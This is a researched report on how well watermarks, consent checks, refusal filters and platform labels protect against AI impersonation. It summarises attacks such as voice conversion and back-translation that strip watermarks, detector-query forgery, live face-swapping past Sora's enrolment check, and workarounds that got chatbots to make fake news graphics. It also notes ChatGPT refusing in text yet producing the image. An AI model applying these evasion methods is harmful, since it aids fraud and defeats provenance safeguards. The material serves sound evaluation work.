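The table shows the share of watermarked clips that Juvela's detectors found at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column shows results for Juvela's own watermark, which was trained to survive two neural codecs, Mimi and SNAC.

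| Change to the speech | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Frequencies above 4,000 hertz removed | 100% | 100% | 69.4% |
| Opus at 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Simulated room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| DAC (neural codec) | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second (neural codec) | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
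| SpeechTokenizer (neural codec) | 2.2% | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| Mimi (neural codec) | 1.3% | 0.2% | 83.6% |
| Three neural codecs in a row | 1.8% | 0.1% | 21.9% |

At this false positive rate, a detector would flag about 1% of clips by chance, so AudioSeal and WavMark were effectively undetectable after the neural codecs Mimi and SpeechTokenizer. Juvela's watermark did much better against both, even though its training did not include SpeechTokenizer. But it did worse than AudioSeal under every condition that resembles an ordinary phone call, so AudioSeal would protect the victim better on an old-fashioned phone line.

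Training against one neural codec often gave little protection against others. A version of Juvela's watermark trained only on SNAC survived SNAC in 97% of clips and Mimi in 45%. The version trained only on Mimi survived SNAC in 2%. A watermark that withstands current codecs may therefore fail against new ones.

Several groups have tried to hide the watermark in the features that neural codecs preserve. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) presents DeltaMark, which remained detectable in 89.3% of clips after four passes through EnCodec, compared with 11.2% for AudioSeal. A version trained without EnCodec still reached 87.0%, so most of the improvement probably comes from where DeltaMark puts the signal. Under heavier compression, detection fell to 54.6% and payload recovery to 4.1%. An investigator might then learn that a clip was synthetic, but not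 which service or customer made it.

*NeuMark* (2026) also works in a codec's internal code, and *CRAW* (2026) adapts Timbre to survive neural codecs. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) shapes the watermark to resemble speech and places it where someone is talking, which makes a network that rebuilds the voice less likely to discard it. The designers of all these systems report better robustness than earlier watermarks had, but they ran the tests themselves.

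*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) adds the watermark during generation. Some speech generators work like language models and choose a sequence of sound tokens, so a secret key can influence those choices much as it does in text. A codec replaces many of the tokens, usually with similar ones, and the detector allows for that. After eight passes through an unfamiliar low-bitrate codec, detection stayed above 50% for 12 of 14 combinations of generator and codec. Anyone running an open model can easily leave out this watermark, as they can with watermarks in the starting noise of images.

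### Voice conversion and other deliberate attacks

Voice conversion software usually changes one person's speech into another's voice, but Özer and colleagues used it to convert each speaker's speech back into that speaker's own voice. This removes the watermark because the software builds new speech from separate descriptions of what someone says and how they sound, and neither description includes the watermark.

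Two conversion programs, tested on five watermarks, raised every watermark's bit error rate to between 49% and 54%, which is no better than guessing. The speech stayed intelligible: a speech-recognition program got 11.5% of words wrong after one of the conversions, compared with 11.4% before. Automatic ratings of naturalness barely changed. Voice-comparison software gave similarity scores of 0.86 and 0.75, where 1 means identical. No human listeners took part, so it is unclear whether a colleague of the speaker would have noticed a difference.

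The test measured only payload bits, and AudioSeal has a separate detection score that might survive when its payload doesn't. This probably wouldn't help much, because Juvela's results show that the detection score also failed after several neural codecs, which rebuild speech in a similar way. The survey *SoK* tested seven watermarks against five voice-conversion programs, one of which Özer and colleagues also used, and likewise found that after conversion the payload could be recovered no better than by guessing.

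Testing a watermark against one change at a time can make it look too strong, because an attack that fails by itself can succeed once a phone line has also distorted the audio. Özer and colleagues passed speech through vocoders, programs that turn a description of speech into sound. One vocoder alone caused errors in only 1.7% of the bits in the VoiceMark watermark. Ordinary distortion alone caused errors in 21.6%, and the two together in 33.3%.

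Some attacks succeed without generative AI. In the survey, slightly changing the pitch of a recording left every watermark with less than 60% of its bits correct, even when the sound quality stayed high. Most of the designers had not included pitch changes in training.

Liu and colleagues also tested an attack that queried each detector for up to 10,000 rounds and adjusted the recording according to the results. It removed WavMark and Timbre while keeping the sound quality good, but could defeat AudioSeal's detection score only by making the speech sound poor. Forging a watermark without white-box access was also difficult, because it noticeably spoiled the recordings. Attackers with white-box access could remove and forge all three watermarks with little loss of quality, which supports San Roman and colleagues' advice to keep the detector's weights secret.

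Watermarks might also protect people who mark their own speeches, because a voice clone trained on those recordings could inherit the mark. In the survey, the Timbre watermark carried over almost perfectly when the researchers trained a speech generator on marked recordings, but not when a ready-made generator copied the voice from a sample without further training. Fraudsters can now clone a voice from a short recording, so a politician could not rely on this protection.

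### Tests during live calls

To check a call for a cloning company's watermark, a victim would need that company's detector running on the phone or in the network. The comparative studies ran their detectors on stored recordings, not live calls. Two research systems give the recipient a detector, but it looks for a mark that genuine callers add to their own speech. A call without the mark is therefore suspicious, whichever program made the voice.

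The first system, CallShield, requires the caller and recipient to share a secret key beforehand. During a call, the recipient's phone sends a random challenge hidden in the sound, and the caller's phone uses the key to calculate the right answer. Rabhi and colleagues hide one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech, or 25 bits per second. Expanding the challenge and the answer to 511 bits each lets the phones correct up to 55 errors, but each then takes about 20 seconds to send.

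Without that redundancy, the phones recovered a 16-bit message perfectly only 67% of the time on clean speech, and less than 20% after some kinds of noise or filtering. With error correction and repeated attempts, 99.2% of authentications succeeded on clean speech and more than 95% under common distortions. No impostor without the key got through. The average authentication took 63 seconds, which is slow but acceptable before approving a transfer of millions. Rabhi and colleagues used recordings of real phone conversations but simulated the phone network.

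The second system is the only one of these that researchers tried on live calls. In *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the caller's phone sends out sound too high to hear and measures how it reflects off the moving mouth and jaw. The phone turns these movements into a watermark in the speech. A clone played from a computer has no matching mouth and jaw movements, so it should fail the check.

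Five people tried the system over eight days, and it recognised the genuine speaker throughout. But the calls ran over the internet between the researchers' own apps, so the trial doesn't show how the system would perform on a mobile network or WhatsApp. In separate codec tests, the detector recognised 98% of genuine speech after G.711, a traditional phone codec, but wrongly accepted 19% of other speech, the same share as with no codec. After Opus at 48 kilobits per second, it performed worse than chance, recognising only 8% of genuine speech and wrongly accepting 50% of other speech.

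An impostor can also move their own mouth in time with the cloned speech. In a laboratory imitation of this attack, the system accepted between 30% and 37% of the fakes. Hao and colleagues timed three voice-conversion programs, which needed between 36 and 179 milliseconds. They argue that converting a voice live takes too long to be practical, but these times are below the 200 milliseconds that Rabhi and colleagues consider tolerable, although a real call would add other delays.

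Both systems need the same software at each end. Either would have protected Fideuram's chairman only if he and the real law-firm partner had installed the software before the fraud, and he had treated its absence from the call as a reason to stop.

### Paraphrasing and back-translation of text

Unlike speech watermarks, text watermarks don't have to survive a phone line, but text is easy to reword. Ng and colleagues tested SynthID-Text against paraphrasing programs, word-by-word edits and back-translation (translating a text into another language and back), using answers to 100 writing prompts.

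Watermarked answers had an average detection score of 0.563, compared with 0.501 for unwatermarked ones. Ng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it pushed the score below 0.5. By that measure, back-translation worked 2% or 3% of the time, and Pegasus, the most successful paraphrasing program, worked 14% of the time. But a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would be unusable, because about half of all unwatermarked texts score above it.

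A threshold of about 0.522 would give a false positive rate of 1% if the scores follow a bell curve. The table shows how many texts a detector with this threshold would still catch, estimated from the published averages and spreads, and the average number of grammatical errors per text.

| Change to the text | Average score | Estimated detection | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 99% | 2.3 |
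| Back-translation through German | 0.526 | 62% | 2.2 |
| Paraphrase with Pegasus | 0.538 | 66% | 0.1 |
| Swapping words | 0.512 | 13% | 9.9 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.510 | 9% | 24.4 |

On these estimates, an impersonator could hide the watermark in more than a third of messages just by using a program to translate them into another language and back, without worsening the grammar. Replacing words would hide it far more often but leave text so clumsy that a recipient might become suspicious. Ng and colleagues rank Pegasus as the most effective attack because its scores varied widely and more of them fell below 0.5, but on average it left more of the watermark than back-translation did.

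The same problem affects their result for Provable Robust Watermarking, a relative of the green-list scheme. They report that Pegasus removed this watermark from 23% of texts, but they counted it as removed only when the z-score was below 0. The highest score after paraphrasing was 3.54, so a detector with the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use would have missed the watermark in every paraphrased text.

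A third watermark hides a digital signature in the text so that anyone can check it without a secret key. Every attack, including deleting a few words, removed it from every text.

Pegasus and the other paraphrasing program are much older than today's chatbots, which can reword a message more fluently. A fraudster would therefore probably have to accept less damage to the text now than there was in these tests.

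### Extra tournament rounds

Omidi and colleagues prove that the average score used by SynthID-Text's simplest detector becomes less reliable as the number of tournament rounds grows. They use this weakness in a black-box attack that they say completely breaks the system.

The earlier example of "overcast" at 60% and "grey" at 40% helps explain the weakness. In the first round, the winning word has an average score of 0.62. The winners are more alike than the original candidates, so more second-round matches are between two copies of the same word, and the average score falls to about 0.61. After many rounds, almost every match is between identical words, and the scores are random. Including them in the overall average brings it closer to 0.5 and makes the watermark's signal from the early rounds harder to detect.

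A detector that gave more weight to the early rounds should be less affected. The proof concerns the plain average, and Google has not disclosed the settings of its live system, so it is unclear how far the result applies to text from Gemini.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

The tests so far concern people who want to hide a watermark, but someone who wants to discredit an AI company, or to pass off a false statement as its chatbot's work, needs to keep it. Pang (2024), in *No free lunch in LLM watermarking*, tested this kind of attack on the green-list scheme. GPT-4 changed fewer than three words in each watermarked passage to make it inaccurate or reverse its meaning, and the detector still flagged 94.17% of the altered passages as watermarked. Pang checked 100 by hand and judged 92 both fluent and wrong.

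In one example, a passage described an early computer as 1,000 times faster than any other calculator. The altered version said "slower", but the z-score of the whole passage fell only from 4.93 to 4.36.

Forgers can also learn a watermark's pattern by collecting a lot of text. With 2.2 million tokens from a model that used a single secret key, forgery succeeded 91% of the time. Rotating between three keys cut this to 13%, but adding keys also makes the watermark easier to remove. When the operator used more than seven, an attacker could average out their effects by asking the same question repeatedly, and removed the watermark more than 97% of the time.

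Public detectors create a similar conflict because attackers can use them too. By checking possible words against a detector, Pang reduced the watermark's median z-score to 1.43 with no loss of fluency, and could also forge the watermark. Adding random noise to the detector's answers stopped the forgeries and lowered its accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.2%, but did not prevent attackers from removing the watermark.

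### Short messages and other languages

Ng and colleagues deliberately used fairly long texts, and Pang's examples run to several sentences. Even without edits, a watermark would be hard to detect in a message as short as the one to Fideuram's chairman, and a light paraphrase could be enough to hide it.

These text experiments also used English. They used French, German and Spanish only as intermediate languages before translating the text back into English, which restores many of the original words. An impersonator might instead ask a chatbot for a message in English and translate it once, for example into Italian. Almost none of the model's original tokens would remain, and neither study measured how much of the watermark would survive.

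## Audits of refusals and consent checks

Refusals and consent checks work inside a company's product, so outsiders have to test them by opening an account and seeing what the service will make, whereas researchers can test a watermark on their own computers. Consumer groups, journalists and academics have published several such audits since 2024.

A service that produces a fake may have a faulty safeguard, or it may allow that kind of picture. For example, one company bans realistic pictures of politicians at a protest and another permits them. Interpreting an audit's results therefore requires knowing each company's rules.

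### Six voice-cloning products

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, tested six products for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* It chose companies with free or cheap tools and a range of safeguards, and tried to clone one employee's voice from publicly available recordings. Its director of technology policy described the results to a Senate subcommittee (Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*). Four of the products had no technical means of confirming consent and only required the testers to state, by ticking a box or in a similar way, that they had the right to clone the voice.

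The table combines Brookman's account with details from NBC Miami and IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

| Product | Consent check in March 2025 | Result | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User's own assurance | Testers easily cloned the voice | $5 |
| Speechify | User's own assurance | Testers easily cloned the voice | Free |
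| PlayHT | User's own assurance | Testers easily cloned the voice | Free |
| Lovo | User's own assurance | Testers easily cloned the voice | Free |
| Resemble AI | Speech recorded in real time | The check accepted a recording, but the clone was not "compelling" | $1 |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | A clone from another service could supply the statement | Free |

Reports of the test give different totals because they judge safeguards by different standards. Consumer Reports said four companies failed to take basic steps, while NBC Miami counted five products with safeguards that were easy to bypass. The fifth was Resemble AI's. Its software could not tell a live speaker from a recording, but the testers who got past it did not get a convincing fake. A better recording might have produced a better clone.

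Descript's check was the strongest of the six, but an impostor needed only a clone of the victim's voice to fake the consent statement, and four of the other five products would make one on the user's word alone. Descript also asked customers only for a name, an email address or both, as did Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. Brookman recommends that companies also collect credit card details, so that investigators can trace a fraudulent recording to a customer.

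Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* acknowledges that its sample was small, that part of its information came from the companies themselves, and that some companies did not reply. The testers picked companies to show a range of practices, so the result of four out of six is not an estimate for the whole industry. They also did not test blocklists of well-known voices, because the employee whose voice they cloned was not famous. But the main finding doesn't depend on a large sample, because a tick-box does not examine the voice and would accept any other voice just as readily.

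### ElevenLabs and Speechify since the test

ElevenLabs now describes much stronger protection in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), last updated in October. The company says a check called Voice CAPTCHA compares the uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. The company says it also screens uploads against its list of "no-go voices", looks for scams in what customers ask a voice to say, and has begun to add Google's SynthID watermark to its audio. These measures cover most of what Consumer Reports recommended, but ElevenLabs gives no figures for how often impostors get past them or how often they block honest customers.

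A later test of Speechify, reported in Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), was much less encouraging. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the complaint, dated 27 July, for American attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. By then Speechify was asking users to read a script aloud before it cloned a voice, but the testers found that it accepted speech that did not match the script, and recordings in place of a live speaker. Users then ticked a box and entered a name, and the software accepted any name.

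The testers cloned the voices of a private person and Joe Biden. They had the Biden clone repeat the 2024 robocall message that told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Speechify also read out, without a warning, scripts based on common frauds, including a boss asking for gift cards and a grandchild asking for bail money. Its terms of service already banned deceptive clones made without consent, but the company failed to enforce this rule.

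The complaint is an advocacy document, and it omits the number of attempts the testers made. Even so, a single success shows that the software did not reliably compare the speech with the script. The complaint's claim that fraudulent accounts leave no trail to a real person is less convincing. Its own price list includes voice cloning in a $19-a-month plan, and a subscription normally leaves a payment record, although a criminal might use a stolen card.

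Only the companies can say how often people try to clone voices without consent. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED to ask how many users they had flagged for breaking their rules, and what share they had caught before, rather than after, a voice was generated (Joint Economic Committee, *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation*, 2026). Such figures would be more useful than another small test, though they would leave out violations the companies missed. ElevenLabs told Axios that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", and the other three did not immediately respond (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026).

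### Pictures of public figures

In October 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. CJR published the results, which ranged from no refusals to almost nothing but refusals:

- **Grok** allowed all fifteen.
- **Meta AI** refused only one, the singer Taylor Swift.
- **ChatGPT** allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York.
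- **Sora** made no video of a person unless the user tagged that person's enrolled character, as with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Google's Gemini, which had only just begun to allow such pictures, had until then been among the strictest services in the centre's testing.

ChatGPT's result is the hardest to interpret. Public figures could opt out, so some refusals may have been correct and others filter errors, and an outsider can't tell which. The pictures ChatGPT did produce were mostly within its rules, since a protest is an ordinary setting for a politician.

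Even when a generator accepts a request, it may not produce a usable fake. Grok and Meta AI both accepted the request for a picture of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor, but neither produced an accurate likeness. Counting refusals means recording these pictures as failures of the safeguard, although they would have fooled few people who knew Mamdani's face. Generators often produce worse likenesses of people who appear in fewer training pictures, which gives less famous people some accidental protection unless the user can upload a photograph.

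NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested requests that were clearly meant to mislead. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, report that NewsGuard's analysts prompted Google's Nano Banana Pro with 30 false claims that had recently spread online, five in each of six categories, such as health, American politics and major brands. The generator produced a picture for all 30 at the first attempt, including all nine that involved public figures.

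Even with perfect compliance, the small numbers leave some uncertainty. If the prompts were a random sample of similar requests, 30 successes out of 30 would suggest that the generator accepted at least 90% of them, while 9 out of 9 would be consistent with a true rate as low as 72%. The larger problem is that the sample was not random, because NewsGuard chose claims that suited pictures. NewsGuard's own analysts also judged how convincing the results were.

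The generator added details to some pictures that would help an impersonator but were not in the prompts. When asked for a news broadcast, it included a real presenter. When asked for a post by the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, it added her name and an invented account handle. Chomnalez and Rubinson think the model had searched for extra information. A filter that checks only for names in the prompt would miss a likeness that the model adds.

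Google had no stated rule against depicting public figures with Nano Banana Pro, but its general policy banned misleading activities. Google asked NewsGuard for the pictures and then did not comment on them.

### Fake posts from real news outlets

An impersonator can exploit an organisation's credibility without copying anyone's face. In the summer of 2026, the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots to make social media posts that appeared to come from real news outlets. It used eight false claims, including that the German chancellor had resigned. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* summarised the results in August.

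ChatGPT produced most of the fakes immediately and the rest after simple workarounds, and CORRECTIV found its results the most convincing. Gemini complied more directly, but its pictures contained visible mistakes in the text. Microsoft's Copilot imitated the style of *Tagesschau*, Germany's main television news programme, and always added a small notice that the picture was AI-generated. Meta AI produced a result in only one case, and that result left out the false claim.

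In one run, ChatGPT replied that it could not help make a graphic that resembled a real news brand and presented an unsupported claim as fact. It then generated the graphic. This can happen when one part of a service writes the reply, another makes the picture, and nothing ensures that a refusal by one stops the other. An auditor who recorded only the written replies would have counted the safeguard as successful.

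Whether ChatGPT refused also depended on the outlet. It imitated *Tagesschau*, the newspaper *Bild* and CORRECTIV itself, but not the BBC or *The New York Times*. OpenAI did not explain the difference to CORRECTIV, but said that it was still improving its safeguards and that deception was against its policies. Its filters may have recognised some brands and not others. If so, a local bank or a small country's ministry would probably have even less protection than *Tagesschau*, though none of the audits described here tested that.

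Fakes of this kind were already circulating. In late July a false *Tagesschau* report, apparently made with ChatGPT, spread on four social networks. It claimed a Russian link to an attack on Berlin's Christopher Street Day parade.

CORRECTIV cautions that its test is not an overall verdict on the four models, because other prompts or outlets could give different results. Meta AI, for example, was one of the two most permissive services in the Tow Center's test but the strictest in CORRECTIV's. Meta may have tightened its rules in the ten months between the tests, or its filters may be stricter about false news than about famous faces. Gemini's results were more consistent, as it was still producing fake news graphics about eight months after NewsGuard's audit.

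### Sora's identity check

Tests of prompts don't show whether an impostor could enrol as somebody else. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, tried to do so when OpenAI launched Sora on 30 September 2025. Its chief executive, Colman, claims in *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours* that the team enrolled as several business leaders and entertainers within a day.

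Sora's liveness check required users to turn their heads and speak numbers. The team passed it using software that changed a person's face and voice in real time. The check confirmed that someone was in front of the camera, but not who it was. OpenAI also tried to recognise protected public figures during enrolment, but according to Colman this failed too.

Colman writes that every attempt succeeded but doesn't give the number of attempts or name the people. The company has a commercial reason to publicise the result, and its article ends by advertising its detector. It reports that this detector flagged all the fakes with more than 95% confidence. That figure is of little use without a false positive rate, because a detector that flagged every video would also have caught them all. CJR mentions the bypass but doesn't describe any independent test of it.

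The basic claim is still plausible, since live face-swapping software already existed and the article shows the screen that Sora displayed after a successful enrolment. But one product's failure in one company's test, on the day the product launched, doesn't support Colman's broader conclusion that companies which build generators cannot police their own output.

Nobody can repeat the test now that Sora has closed. Google's Gemini avatars rely on a similar check and may have the same weakness. Google may also use checks that Sora lacked, so Reality Defender's result doesn't show that Gemini's enrolment fails, but it is a reason to test it.

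### Failures that users found first

Sora had a near-perfect score in the Tow Center's test, but the unauthorised videos of Bryan Cranston showed that its protection of public figures sometimes failed. A small audit can easily miss such failures. If one request in a hundred got through, a test with fifteen names would find no failures 86% of the time, while a service with millions of users would produce many.

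CJR noticed restrictions tightening in the days before it published its results on 9 October. OpenAI promised stronger protection after the Cranston videos but did not publish a failure rate from before or after the change, so outsiders could not measure the improvement.

Sora's rules allowed the disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., so better filters for living people would not have stopped them. A test that used only living politicians would not have revealed this gap in the rules.

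In July 2026, Meta withdrew a feature of its Muse Image generator after a public backlash over consent. Critics complained that the company had buried the opt-out in its settings, according to EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*. The switch also looked almost the same on and off, so people could easily activate the feature by accident. Such a setting is poor evidence of consent even if the software applies it correctly. Most audits would miss this problem because auditors usually test whether a service follows a person's choice, not whether the person understood it.

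In all three cases public complaints led to a change. Cranston had the support of a union and several talent agencies, and King has an estate. A private person whose likeness appears in a fake has much less influence over the company, and may never find out which service made it.

### The same prompts over 18 weeks

Most audits test a service once, but in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent the same 400 prompts to three image services every week from early August to the end of November 2024. They based the prompts on 200 headlines about eight American politicians, taken from both reliable and unreliable news sites. They used two prompts for each headline, with the same meaning but slightly different wording.

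Over the whole period, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked 17.0% of the 7,200 requests and Stability AI's generator blocked 14.8%. StarryAI, a service aimed at artists, blocked none. OpenAI usually blocked between 15% and 20% each week, whereas Stability AI blocked almost nothing until about two weeks before the election, when its rate jumped from under 1% to roughly 64% within a week. The stricter filtering lasted until two weeks after the vote. Greene and colleagues found no announced change of policy to explain it.

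An auditor would therefore have found Stability AI permissive in mid-October and strict at the end of the month, and both findings would have been correct at the time. The results of the one-off tests by the Tow Center, NewsGuard and CORRECTIV likewise hold only for the time of testing.

OpenAI's steady weekly blocking rate was also misleading, because the prompts it blocked kept changing. A single refusal was therefore a poor predictor of whether the next attempt would be blocked. Across the two services that blocked anything, only three prompts were blocked every week. When OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the reworded version only 25% of the time, compared with 96% for Stability AI.

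However, an accepted prompt did not necessarily produce a fake of the politician. OpenAI automatically rewrote requests before passing them to the generator, and only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name. A request for Tim Walz campaigning, for example, became a request for an unnamed white male politician. The rewriting made the protection much stronger than the 17% blocking rate alone suggests, and Greene and colleagues conclude that it effectively limited the system's use for political deepfakes.

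OpenAI has since dropped its general restriction on public figures, so this result no longer describes ChatGPT. The study still illustrates a problem with audit methods, because the researchers could see the rewritten prompts only through OpenAI's API. An auditor who used an ordinary app and got a picture of the wrong man might not know whether the model had drawn the intended person badly or had never received his name.

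The services rarely blocked the same requests. When OpenAI blocked a prompt, Stability AI blocked it in the same week only about 10% of the time, no more often than if the two filters were unrelated. OpenAI's rewriting probably explains part of this. The most permissive service matters most for an impersonator willing to try several, and StarryAI accepted every request.

### Blocking harmless requests

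A service that refused every request would get a perfect score from most of these audits. Consumer Reports tried only to clone a voice without going through the consent process, and NewsGuard and CORRECTIV submitted only false claims. None of the three measured overblocking, the refusal of harmless requests.

The election study comes closest to measuring overblocking, because many of its prompts described ordinary events such as a speech at a party dinner. At its strictest, Stability AI blocked 96% of prompts about people on the two presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about other politicians. It must therefore have blocked many ordinary campaign pictures as well as misleading ones. But Greene and colleagues did not sort their prompts into harmful and harmless, so nobody can calculate an overblocking rate from their results.

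The prompts that were blocked every week suggest that some filters reacted to particular subjects more than to the risk of deception. Stability AI blocked two prompts every week, even in the months when it allowed almost everything else. Both came from headlines about politicians that mentioned sex or sexual harassment. The only prompt that OpenAI blocked every week described Kamala Harris staging a coup against Biden. It came from a headline that used "coup" figuratively, but a photorealistic image of the scene could have misled people.

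The number of refusals is also a poor measure of safety. Greene and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the election. Those requests could have come from fraudsters, satirists or teachers, and some could be repeated attempts by the same person.

As with watermark detectors, even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms when the content it targets is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 requests to Sora 2 were for sexual content using a real person's likeness and the rest were harmless. At the rates OpenAI reported for that category, the checks would block about 98 of the harmful requests and 238 of the harmless ones, so roughly seven in ten refusals would be mistakes. A company might reasonably accept that many mistakes to prevent sexual deepfakes, but be less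 willing to do so when filtering jokes about politicians.

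## Audits of labels on social platforms, and what the law requires

If an AI service generates a fake instead of refusing, and the user posts it unaltered, a label on the post can still warn viewers. Meta, LinkedIn, TikTok, Pinterest and Google, which owns YouTube, have promised to label at least some kinds of AI-generated content. Whether a label appears depends on several companies' software. Auditors test the labelling by posting AI-generated files and checking what viewers would see.

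### From the generator to the viewer

A file goes through five steps before a viewer sees a label, and any of them can fail without an attacker:

1. **Marking:** The generator attaches metadata, adds a watermark, or both. Some products skip this step. The version of Sora for developers added neither Content Credentials nor the app's visible logo, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).
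2. **Uploading:** The user saves the file and sends it to the platform. A phone or app that converts the file on the way may discard its metadata.
3. **Re-encoding:** The platform compresses the file and makes copies for different screens. Unless its software transfers the metadata, the published copies have none.
4. **Scanning:** The platform looks for a mark. It has to read any metadata before re-encoding destroys it, and to find another company's watermark it needs that company's detector.
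5. **Labelling:** The platform shows viewers a notice. Some platforms read Content Credentials but use them only internally, as Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception.

If each step worked 90% of the time and the failures were independent, only 59% of AI-generated files would end up with a label.

### Two tests in October 2025

The Washington Post made a video with Sora and confirmed that its metadata included the phrase "Created using Generative AI". It then posted the video to eight platforms using their default settings. All eight removed the metadata from the published copy. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

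The test used only one video, so it can show that a platform failed but not how often it fails. YouTube's notice shows that a platform can recognise a video and still remove its metadata. A journalist who later downloads the video can't use the metadata to check its origin, and if someone reposts it on a second platform, that platform has no metadata to read.

For its first, much larger audit, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos.

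Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Incompatible standards between companies can't excuse those failures, because each company ran both the generator and the platform. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI didn't respond.

### Why the results differed in March 2026

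Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table combines Indicator's results with an analysis by IPTC, the news industry's standards body, showing which generators' files each platform recognised.

| Platform | Share labelled | Files recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from Google and OpenAI, but not Meta's |
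| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All from OpenAI, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's |

Differences in metadata formats caused much of the variation. OpenAI and Google put the AI notice inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta AI puts it in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn reads the notice in C2PA manifests but not in ordinary photo metadata, and Instagram appears to do the opposite. Pinterest reads both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex C2PA records.

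This explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%. If the three companies' tools supplied similar numbers of files, each platform labelled nearly everything from two of the companies and nothing from the third. LinkedIn would therefore have labelled every Gemini picture and Pinterest none, a difference the average doesn't show. On the same assumption, YouTube missed about half of the files from Google's own tools, and Instagram missed more than half of those from Meta's.

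IPTC recommends that generators write the notice in both formats. This would probably raise the scores quickly, but ordinary photo metadata has no signature, so anyone could add the AI tag to a genuine photograph and get the platform to label it as AI-generated.

Indicator also found that the result depended on the device used for the upload. This may be because some phones convert files. An auditor who posts everything from a computer could therefore get a different score from one who posts the same files from a phone.

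Both audits simulated a casual user who chooses a mainstream generator and does not try to hide that the content is AI-generated. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, instead examined posts that other people had made. Only about half of the TikTok search results containing AI images had a label. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but that is three posts out of 13, too few for a reliable rate. Such counts also include only the images that researchers recognise as AI-generated, so they may leave out the most convincing fakes.

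Gutelle (2026) reports that TikTok has since joined C2PA's steering committee, but membership does not reliably show what a company does. Meta was already on the committee when Indicator found that Meta's generator attached no Content Credentials.

### How viewers respond

A label helps only if people see it. YouTube's notice in the Post's test was easy to miss, and AI Forensics found that TikTok users often disclosed their use of AI in a long list of hashtags, where few viewers would look.

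Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated was effective at informing people that it was fake, according to the Post. Their finding concerns content that has a label, and in Indicator's first audit two-thirds of the posts had none.

Patchy labelling could make matters worse if viewers come to assume that unlabelled videos are real. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned Indicator that inconsistent labels might affect online trust in unexpected ways. Bandara fears the opposite, that people will distrust every photograph and video until someone proves it authentic.

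A missing label is weak evidence that a video is real. Suppose that 10% of the videos in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of those, without labelling any real ones by mistake. An unlabelled video then has a 7% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 10% for any video in the feed. If the platform labelled two-thirds, the chance would still be about 3.6%. Deceptive videos are especially likely to go unlabelled, because someone who wants to deceive will choose a tool whose output the platform doesn't recognise.

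### What Article 50 requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of the companies' promises into legal duties. Article 50 applies to providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name. They must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as synthetic. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Files made before August do not need a mark.

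The law requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret robustness to cover both common alterations and adversarial attacks, so a company can't comply just by using marks that survive compression and cropping.

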